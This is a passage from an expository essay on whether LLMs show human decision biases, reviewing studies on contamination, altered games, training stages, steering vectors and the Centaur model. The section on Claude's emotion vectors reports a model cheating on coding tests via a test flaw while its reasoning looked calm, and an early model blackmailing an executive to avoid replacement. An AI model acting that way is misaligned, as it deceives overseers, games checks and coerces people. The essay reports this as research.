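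Jev's other biases did not all depend on familiar wording. In the textbook framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points, as the human finding predicts. In an edited problem, the loss description lowered that probability by 11 points, similar to the reversal in one of Payne's stories. But money already spent on a project made Jev slightly more inclined to continue it in both versions, by about 6 points in the original and about 9 in the edited one, although Jev still rejected the investment every time.

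*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall the items of well-known psychological questionnaires, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a requested score. But a model may not use what it knows about a study. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that models were no more accurate about the results of highly cited studies than about others. They were right only 39 per cent of the time about a famous experiment in which daycare centres fined parents for arriving late. Citations are only a rough measure of how often a result appears in training text, but the finding is still some evidence against simple recall.

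### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separately varied the content and the model's awareness of the experiment. Each task used either textbook or invented material, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Most of the tests used gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

In the framing task, people typically choose the sure option about 50 percentage points more often when the outcomes are described as gains than as losses. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment. Naming it raised the difference to 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one. Memory of the textbook result would not explain the larger effect on the invented problem. More likely, the model had learned how participants in framing experiments behave and reproduced that behaviour,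 as the persona selection model might predict. The name may also have worked as an instruction. Bose suggests checking this by giving tasks the wrong name, but has not yet done so.

An investor asking for advice does not mention a framing experiment, so the 2-point result is the relevant one for predicting the model's advice. The human finding would have predicted this model's behaviour poorly, even though a researcher who named the experiment could have reported a successful replication.

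Recall may play a larger role in other models. In a test of conformity, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. With a prompt that included the experiment's name and an instruction to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46 per cent of the time. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate fell to 4 per cent. For gpt-oss-120B, the same change lowered the rate only from 97 to 86 per cent.

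Invented material can make a reasonable answer look like an extreme bias. The anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about facts it had learned, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when asked about invented quantities, because it had no other information about them.

### Changing the payoffs

A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the behaviour recorded in people no longer makes sense. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with 12 open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally leaves both with nothing, but people often refuse offers below about a third of the points. In the altered game, a player who refused received 40 points.

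Offers of 33 and 37 are the most informative because a model that repeats the human threshold will accept them, while one that compares the payoffs will refuse. People would presumably refuse them too, so a model that has learned how people choose, and not just what they chose in the original game, should also refuse.

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, refused nearly every offer up to 37 and accepted those from 40 upwards. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised human threshold, but Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, where the human threshold comes from. A careless comparison of the payoffs would explain its choices about as well. Qwen3-8B even accepted 10 points instead of 40, which neither memory nor calculation explains.

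A repeated game in which two players choose to cooperate or defect provides better evidence of copying. People often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. However, a model's ability to name the games did not predict its behaviour in any of them.

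### Telling models what people did

In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih put reports of human behaviour into prompts for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts described an experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin flips that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version, most people were loss averse and refused to risk $4 or more. In the other, most were gain seeking and refused only the $7 loss. The prompts also described the experiment as either "very large", with 10,583 people, or "very small", with 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih then asked the models whether they would accept each flip themselves, in 100 separate sessions for each version.

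The table shows the average λ, the weight on losses relative to gains. The second column, calculated with the paper's method, is the λ of someone who always gives the majority's answer.

| People in the prompt | Following the majority | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

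Qwen's values are almost exactly those of someone who looks up what most people did and copies it. GPT-4o's values moved in the same direction, but much less.

Sample size made no significant difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. But it should have made little difference, because even a sample as small as 43 gives the best estimate available to someone with no other information. Someone whose previous opinion was worth as much as data from ten people should move 43/53, or 81 per cent, of the way towards the small sample's result, and nearly all the way towards the large one's. For GPT-4o, the gap between the loss-averse and gain-seeking versions was 0.146 with the small sample, which is 79 per cent of the 0.185 gap with the large one. The difference between these gaps could easily be chance, and Qwen showed no such discount, but the data hardly show that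 GPT-4o ignored the statistics. It is stranger that the models followed other people at all, since the odds and payoffs were known. Perhaps they took the question to be about what a participant would do.

Two earlier experiments in the paper used invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with the same objective value. After reading that people preferred, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models tended to favour Tenits too. They favoured Tenits about as strongly after reading that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, although that choice shows only that people like more money. However, the prompt introduced these choices by saying that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion, but the paper has no human comparison group.

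In the last experiment, the models read the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract that reported a human λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the one that reported 1.07. Qwen's values were 1.17 and 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the models were instructed to answer "using only" the information provided, and nearly all of it was about how people choose.

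I think the experiments support the word "mimicry" but not "without understanding". In the first currency experiment, 37.5 per cent of sessions followed people's preference when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, but only 17 per cent did when it halved the payoff. When GPT-4o answered all the coin flips together, the reported behaviour influenced it only on the even $6 bet, where accepting and refusing have the same expected value. It is quite sensible to follow others mainly when doing so sacrifices little expected payoff.

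The subtitle, "The Origins of Decision Bias in Large Language Models", claims even more. The experiments changed prompts, not training, so they cannot show where a model's usual biases come from. One result suggests that reports in the training text have little effect by themselves. Many of those reports presumably describe people weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains, but GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09 with no paper in the prompt.

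### Which stage of training matters?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did change the training. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They first trained each model three times on its usual set, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. This showed how much the biases vary by chance. They then trained each model on the other's set, again with three seeds.

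They scored every resulting model on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. A score above 0 means a bias in the expected human direction. Together, the scores form a *bias vector*,

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂),

and models with similar biases have vectors that are close together.

Chance had some effect on individual scores, which varied between seeds slightly more than scores on a knowledge test did, but averaging over seeds recovered much of the original pattern. To compare the other two causes, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the vectors either by pretrained model or by instruction set and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 if the groups are tight and well separated and near 0 if they overlap. The score was 0.104 for pretraining, 0.028 for instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Fully trained versions of Llama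 2 7B and Mistral 7B from other developers also grouped mainly by pretrained model.

Pretraining therefore explained the grouping best, though only weakly. Models with the same pretraining were about 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 per cent for models with the same instructions.

"Planted" also needs some qualification, because OLMo scored close to 0 before instruction training on the three biases that the paper compares before and after it. One of these biases is a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Instruction training by OLMo's developers moved its score for this bias to −0.32, while T5's rose to 0.50. The pretrained model seems to influence which biases later training brings out, even if they are barely visible beforehand.

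None of this shows that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and "pretraining" covers those differences too. Both models learned from a lot of human writing, yet some of their biases went in opposite directions, so we could not have predicted the direction of these biases just from knowing that the models learned from people. The instruction training also used example answers, not human ratings, so the study provides little evidence about how much raters contribute.

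### People learn from others too

Even if a model got its habits of choice from human text, that would not make them shallow, because people get many of theirs from parents, teachers and books. A student who learns in class to multiply each prize by its probability has copied the method, but can use it on bets that nobody has described. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar point about creativity, which in people also relies heavily on imitating and rearranging earlier material. It also notes that we might still call a test contaminated if a new question is only a minor variation on an old one, so it is hard to say how new a question needs to be.

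This reply seems right, but it shows only that a mechanism learned from text could be general. People also learn differently from models. A person who hears that gambling is foolish can lose money and find out what that is like, whereas pretraining mostly provides what people wrote about their choices, often without whatever led to them. A model can predict the sentence "most people refuse the bet" without weighing losses and gains, but it might need to weigh them to predict what a character in an unfamiliar story will do with their savings.

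Researchers could test this by pretraining small models on text that excludes psychology papers and popular accounts of them but keeps ordinary stories and arguments about money. If such a model still gave losses extra weight in new bets, it could not have learned to do so from reports of experiments.

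## What do changes made inside a model show?

Training a model from scratch to test one explanation is expensive. With an open model, researchers can instead change its internal calculations while it answers and see whether its choices change.

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. It passes through 42 layers, each of which adds something to it, and the final version determines the scores for the next token. Researchers call this running list the *residual stream*. To steer the model, they add another list of the same length, the steering vector v, at a chosen layer:

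h(new) = h + c × v,

where h is the original list and c sets the strength. A negative c pushes the other way.

Researchers often find such a vector by subtracting one set of activations from another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses impatience as an example. A model reads an offer of $10 now or $100 in a week, followed once by the impatient answer and once by the patient one. The difference between the activations in the two cases, taken over 250 such examples, gives a vector for impatience.

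This difference is only a correlation. A pattern that is strong whenever a model refuses bets might merely reflect that the text mentions losses. If researchers strengthen the pattern without changing the prompt and refusals rise, their intervention must have caused the rise. They also need the control mentioned earlier, in which they add an unrelated vector of the same strength.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could detect from Gemma 3 4B's activations whether an outcome was settled, but changing those activations did not reliably change how much the model bet. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in a share they still own, and fewer once they have settled the loss by selling. From 756 pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett calculated the difference between Gemma's activations for settled and unsettled outcomes. In new pairs, this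 direction identified the settled outcome 91 per cent of the time. They then steered the model along it while Gemma placed bets of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered towards "unsettled", and the median change was zero.

The steering changed only one layer of one small model, at the last token. Similar steering barely changed Gemma's answer to a direct question about whether an outcome was settled, so the intervention may have been too weak for a fair test. Even without steering, Gemma answered that question correctly only 52 per cent of the time. A researcher could read the distinction between settled and unsettled outcomes from Gemma's activations, but Gemma made little use of it.

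### A vector from 3,000 choices

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built a vector from a model's own choices. They asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. They then kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, shuffled the order and asked again, until the model had made 3,000 choices. Each prompt showed only the current pair.

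This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for drawing samples from an unknown distribution. Let π(z) be how strongly Gemma favours gamble z, and suppose it chooses a new gamble z′ over the current one with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

Over many rounds, the share of rounds in which each gamble is the current one will then be proportional to π. If there were only two gambles and Gemma's preference for one were three times as strong, that gamble would be current 75 per cent of the time. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths smoothed the results into a map of Gemma's preferences over every combination of the three probabilities. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory reproduced the shape of this map well.

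Next, they asked Gemma to say in one word how appealing each gamble was, and recorded its activations. At each layer, they looked for weights w that predicted a gamble's height on the map from these activations, by minimising

prediction error + 10 × Σ|wₖ|.

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The remaining weights, scaled to a length of 1, became the steering vector for that layer.

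They compared this vector with two others. One came from the same gambles but used the highest price Gemma would pay for each gamble instead of Gemma's choices. The other was the difference between activations for words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

The first test used four well-known choices. One was between a sure $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and another was between a sure $5 and a 5 per cent chance of $100. The other two replaced these gains with losses. Both vectors derived from Gemma's behaviour made it gamble more when added and less when subtracted, with c as large as 900, while the word-based vector had little effect. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in a graph.

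Gemma also rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping, from 1 to 7. The choice-based vector moved the ratings most in both directions. The price-based vector came second when added and last when subtracted.

Finally, Gemma completed sentences such as "I think riding a motorcycle…". Subtracting the choice-based vector produced "is not for everyone", and adding it produced "is a very exhilarating experience". Adding it also made phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" more common. But Zhu, Yan and Griffiths judged the text by word clouds and examples, and not every example fits the pattern. Gemma condemned cheating in an exam whether they added or subtracted the vector.

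### How far does the effect carry over?

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths built the vector without using losses or everyday risks, but it affected tasks involving each. This suggests that the tasks share some internal cause, though that cause need not be an attitude to risk. The map shows how strongly Gemma favoured each gamble, and the activations came from a question about appeal. The vector might therefore make Gemma respond more favourably to things in general, which would also explain the lenient comments.

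The vector does not obviously correspond to any one number in prospect theory either. None of the four choices mixes gains with losses, so λ cancels out. Raising σ towards 1 would make Gemma gamble more over gains but less over losses. Lowering γ would make a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 more attractive, but a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 less attractive. If the vector increased gambling on all four choices, it acted more like a general preference for the gamble. It may even have made Gemma more likely to answer "A", because the paper's example prompt lists the gamble as option A. Swapping the order of the options would test this.

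The word "transfer" also overstates the result. The choice-based vector changed choices most at layer 39, close to the output, and ratings most at layer 8. Each layer had its own vector, so the two results came from different vectors. Choosing the best layer for each task after seeing the results also makes the transfer look stronger. If the choice-based and price-based vectors both captured Gemma's attitude to risk, they should be similar at every layer. Their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41, but 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1.

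In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more strictly in four open models. The model chose how many cards to turn over in one task and how far to inflate a balloon in the other. In both, going further earned more points but risked losing them. The researchers built some vectors from the model's own choices in one task and others from descriptions of risk-taking people. They steered the same layers in every test and compared the effects with those of random vectors.

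The vectors built from choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. But their effect on the other task was only 7 per cent as large, and they hardly changed the model's answers to questionnaires about itself. The vectors built from descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector of each kind, reversing the one built from descriptions, and this moved questionnaire answers and behaviour in opposite directions 77 per cent of the time.

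A model steered to describe itself as a gambler may therefore not gamble, which the persona selection model does not easily explain. People's appetite for risk also differs between areas of life, so even a humanlike mechanism might not carry over completely. But when an effect shrinks to 7 per cent between a card task and a balloon task, there is little reason to assume that a result about lotteries applies to investment advice.

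### Fear and desperation in Claude

If an emotion such as fear makes people loss averse, researchers could look for its counterpart in a model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such a search in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back into the model and identified each emotion's characteristic pattern of activations.

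To check that these vectors responded to more than emotional words, they wrote prompts in which a user had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted advice, varying only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

They then gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible, but a flaw in the tests allowed a shortcut. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating and subsided once the cheating solution passed. Across similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Sometimes Claude's written reasoning stayed composed even as the "desperate" vector caused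 it to cheat, so reading the chain of thought would not have revealed the cause.

The same vectors changed Claude's behaviour in a test where, as a company's email assistant, it learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent with a stronger "desperate" vector and a weaker "calm" one, and fell to zero with the opposite changes. A stronger vector did not always produce more blackmail. Moderate "anger" increased it, but with strong "anger" Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

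Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do. It does not claim that Claude feels anything or works as a human brain does. It also notes that the released model rarely blackmails anyone. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood, so findings about how a bad mood affects people's later, unrelated decisions may not apply to Claude.

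Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that even the word "functional" is too strong, because fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, whereas every pass through Claude's network has the same structure. But how strongly a token draws on earlier ones depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could narrow a model's attention too. Researchers could test whether adding the "afraid" vector makes Claude draw more on the dose and less on the rest of the message.

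Goldenberg and Gross also point out that the same emotion produces different patterns in human brains, while Claude seems to have one consistent pattern for each emotion. Some of that consistency comes from the method, because combining many stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ.

### Loss aversion without an amygdala

The amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain, is involved in fear. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) tested two people who had lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. One bet offered an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, which most people refuse, according to Caltech, where the researchers worked. The two patients took risky bets much more often than people of similar age and education, and showed far less loss aversion. They still responded normally to changes in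 expected value and risk, so they had not simply become reckless or confused.

Brain scans alone would not have led to this conclusion. Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, note that an earlier scanning study had found no role for the amygdala in loss aversion. Conversely, two scanning studies had linked the framing effect to the amygdala, but Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, found the effect in twins whose amygdalae had degenerated. The twins gambled 15 and 18 percentage points more often when the outcomes were presented as losses, compared with 23 points for people without such damage.

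The amygdala's role in loss aversion is plausible but not settled. These studies involved only four patients in total, and their brains may have adapted to the damage since childhood. The twins also seemed to gamble more in both versions, so amygdala damage may increase gambling in general. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* used another task and found that damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure, changed how people responded to larger potential losses, while amygdala damage did not.

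### Can a direction play the part of a brain region?

The amygdala is a piece of tissue with many functions, while a direction is a pattern spread across the same numbers that carry everything else the model is processing. On the functionalist view described earlier, they could still play the same role in a decision. For loss aversion, each would have to respond more strongly as the possible loss grows, and give that loss more weight without changing the value of gains.

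The experiments so far do not compare like with like, because brain damage takes something away and steering usually adds something. An injection of adrenaline can make a heart race, but hearts also race for other reasons. Likewise, adding "desperate" shows that this pattern can make Claude cheat, but not that Claude's ordinary cheating depends on it. A closer equivalent of brain damage is to remove the direction from the activations, as Kocielnik and colleagues did in some of their tests:

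h(new) = h − (h · v)v.

Here v has a length of 1, and h · v measures how much of v the activations h contain. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h · v is 3, and subtracting 3v from h leaves (0, 4).

In a matched pair of experiments, people and a model would consider the same bets in random order. The model would have to be loss averse to begin with, which rules out models with a λ of about 1. In the experiment with people, researchers could use ultrasound to disturb the amygdala temporarily. In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) did this to 25 healthy adults who were learning which pictures signalled an electric shock. The ultrasound slowed their early learning compared with sham stimulation, but stimulating the hippocampus in 25 other people did not.

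Researchers would remove the direction in the model that best tracks the possible loss. As controls, they would separately remove a random direction and one that tracks something else, such as the possible gain. The table shows how different effects of the intervention would change the choices of a person or model that starts with λ = 2 and σ = 1 and treats probabilities correctly.

| Effect of the intervention | Even chance to win $20 or lose $15 | Even chance to win $15 or lose $20 | $12 for certain or an even chance of $20 |
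|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuses | refuses | takes the $12 |
| Removes loss aversion (λ = 1) | accepts | refuses | takes the $12 |
| Makes losses irrelevant (λ = 0) | accepts | accepts | takes the $12 |
| Creates a general liking for gambles | accepts more often | accepts more often | gambles more often |
| Disrupts the decision | accepts half the time | accepts half the time | gambles half the time |

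An experiment that used only the first bet could not distinguish these effects. The earlier attempt to reduce ambiguity aversion by steering towards sadness has the same problem. If disturbing the amygdala and removing the direction both produced the pattern for λ = 1, and the controls did not, this would be good evidence that the amygdala and the direction play the same role in such bets.

Researchers could then test a prediction from research on people. Canessa and colleagues cite evidence that when people deliberately regulate their emotions, they become less loss-averse and their amygdala responds less to losses. If the direction plays the amygdala's part in the model, instructing the model to stay detached should make it accept more good bets and also weaken the direction's response to losses. If the model accepts more good bets but that response stays the same, the instruction must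 be working in some other way.

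## Does predicting human choices require human mechanisms?

Researchers can train a model to choose as people do and then study how it does so, instead of searching an existing model for a human mechanism. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur predicts people's choices better than almost every theory they compared it with, so it is a good test of how much successful prediction reveals about mechanism.

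### Ten million choices written as text

Binz and colleagues collected trial-by-trial records from 160 psychology experiments and rewrote them by hand as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Many of the experiments concern gambles or learning from reward, including the Iowa Gambling Task and several slot-machine games. In one of their examples, a participant chooses between a certain 3 points and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, and the text ends with the key the participant pressed to take the certain 3.

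They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict these key presses. They kept Llama's original weights W fixed and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output and α sets the size of the correction. Training changed only L₁ and L₂, which together contain about 105 million numbers, or 0.15 per cent as many as Llama.

### How well does it predict?

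Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. Its score for each choice was −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the key the participant pressed, so lower scores are better. Its average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two keys.

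The table converts the other scores in the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

In the familiar game, players choose a spaceship, which usually flies to one of two planets, and then ask an alien there for treasure. The new story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 included no games with exactly three slot machines and no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment missing from its training data, such as moral decisions and economic games.

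Centaur's lead over the theories comes partly from how Binz and colleagues compared them. They gave each theory one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each participant by reading that person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers typically fit such theories to each participant separately. The theory for the game with three slot machines also used parameters taken from a game with two, and it predicted choices only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 33 per cent of the time.

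Training on records of human choices seems to improve predictions more than using a larger model does. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), training on Psych-101 improved the scores of one family of models by 0.138 to 0.203. After this training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored only 0.019 better than the smallest, with 0.6 billion. This result covers only familiar experiments, and Binz and colleagues found that a smaller version of Centaur was less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

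### Brain recordings and response times

Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, but not their brain activity. Binz and colleagues tested whether its activations could predict brain activity too, using scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the treasure game. For each person and brain region, they used two blocks of the scanning session to fit a formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on the third block. Centaur's activations predicted the recordings consistently better than Llama's did. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, training on Psych-101 raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by only 0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013.

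The first result is more informative than another good prediction of choices would be, but it does not show that Centaur and the brain use the same procedure. Centaur had learned from similar games to track choices and rewards, which the brain also responds to. Another system that tracked them could predict some of the same brain activity, even if it used the information differently or hardly at all. Gemma's activations, for example, distinguished settled losses from unsettled ones, but Gemma made little use of the difference when betting.

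In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that high correlations with brain recordings are easy to obtain. They had three ordinary models write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every choice, and the answers correlated with the recordings at 0.86 to 0.93 on average. But the instructions included an example of typical activity across the 14 regions, so a model could do well by repeating it. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not treat their figures as comparable with Centaur's. Their experiment therefore gives little reason to dismiss the original finding.

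They have a better argument about response times. People tend to respond more slowly when they are undecided, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted nearly 4 million response times better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues observe that this result follows largely from predicting the choices well. If Centaur gives two options equal probabilities whenever people are undecided between them, it will be most uncertain where people are slowest.

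### Predicting the player without understanding the game

Suppose a participant repeats the previous round's key press 90 per cent of the time. A rule that always gives the previous key a 90 per cent chance will score 0.325, which corresponds to a typical probability of 72 per cent, without using any information about the game.

Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from regularities in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the task-specific theories even when the text didn't describe the task, but on some other tasks it did worse than those theories when the text left out the earlier choices.

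In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, including one in which participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. Centaur still beat the theories on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed the instructions but kept the record of each round, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. When they left only the keys that participants had pressed, Centaur beat the theories on two of the four.

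Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The first two changes are weak evidence for this, because a reader who sees that rejecting a leafy tree earned 0 points, and that planting it would have earned 50, can work out much of the task without instructions. Centaur was meant to predict what participants did, not to obey the order to press J. If the record shows someone pressing other keys despite the order, a good predictor should expect this to continue. A fairer test would give real participants new instructions, such as to find the worst slot machine, and check whether Centaur predicted the change in their choices.

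The result with only the keys is harder to explain away, because that text contained no information about trees or rewards. Still, Centaur predicted best with the original text on all four tasks, so it does use information about the task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme. The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about the criticism.

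Namazova and colleagues showed that a model can predict a person's choices well and still behave differently when it makes its own. Someone who repeats their last choice 90 per cent of the time may still switch when a slot machine stops paying. A rule that repeats the last choice 90 per cent of the time predicts most of this person's choices, but when it plays the game itself, it switches at random, regardless of the payoffs. The researchers therefore had Centaur play, adding its own choices to the text instead of a person's.

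In one game, the better of two slot machines became the worse after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama adapted more, although it was worse than Centaur at predicting another player's choices. That player was a simple learning rule and not a person, but the results still show a clear contrast between predicting choices and making them.

In another game, players had either one or six free choices left. People explore more when more choices remain, but Centaur did not show this effect, even though Psych-101 includes the experiment. Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on this game and reported an average reward close to people's (54.1 against 52.8) and a similar tendency to explore unfamiliar options. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since two players can earn similar totals and explore about equally often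 but at different times.

These results weaken cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack's claim, reported in The New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject". They also matter for using such a model to simulate an investor. The model might predict the investor's next trade very well from the previous ones, yet behave nothing like the investor when it trades on its own through a crash.

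### Remembering 256 digits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Centaur would also give a response time of 1 millisecond if prompted to.

The response time shows little about how Centaur chooses, because the model only has to output a number. The memory result is more serious, because Centaur evidently did not acquire the human limit despite training on records of people forgetting digits. Those records come from the digit-memory tests in Psych-101, where Centaur predicted people's answers better than the task-specific theory did. All the digits remain in its input, so it can recover them through attention.

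Centaur can imitate the effects of the human limit on lists like those in its training data, but not on much longer ones. It would probably not have trouble with long lists of investments, even though people do.

### Prediction without a theory

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a step towards a unified account of behaviour but not of cognition, because it does not specify a mechanism. Bowers and colleagues agree in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it.

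Orr and colleagues point out that a theory of cognition rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones. But Llama could presumably have learned this pattern as easily as the real one if Psych-101 had contained it.

Binz and colleagues found that, in a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices 64 per cent of the time but those of an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. The people in the original study had similar difficulty. The gap in accuracy shows that training made Centaur specialise in human behaviour, but it doesn't show that Centaur's design prevents it from learning other behaviour, which is the question Orr and colleagues raised. One could test their claim by training Llama on the artificial player's choices and checking whether it learned them equally well.

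They also object that people and Centaur took different tests. People saw pictures and had to respond in time, whereas Centaur read a description afterwards. Nobody gave the written versions to people. The objection matters less for a choice between two stated lotteries than for a test of quick reactions.

### Does functionalism justify the inference?

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur's proponents assume functionalism without defending it and treat matching outputs as evidence of matching cognition. But even the functionalism described earlier would not justify this inference, because it requires examining the internal steps. Inferring cognition from outputs alone is closer to behaviourism, as Da Pelo and colleagues note.

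Da Pelo and colleagues support their case with an experiment on the treasure game. Five ordinary models, with no training on Psych-101, scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. But these models could use a file showing which aliens would give treasure in each round, which no participant knew. People choose a rewarding alien more often than not, so a model with this file can match their choices fairly often even if it has captured nothing about how people choose. When the file's information was removed, the two models that were retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, only slightly better than the 0.693 expected from guessing.

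Da Pelo and colleagues also rated how far Centaur implements the mechanisms that theories attribute to people in this game, and gave it 0.17 out of 1. It got no credit for learning from feedback, because its weights do not change during the game, or for planning, because it has no explicit representation of where each spaceship is likely to go. But a model could keep updated estimates in its activations, and the study did not look inside Centaur for them. The low score therefore depends on an assumption about where such a mechanism must be, and we cannot conclude from it that Centaur lacks one.

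### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Binz and colleagues describe translating Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and do not claim that it is one already. They give an example of how Centaur might help.

In an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. They turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using a measure called AIC,

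AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

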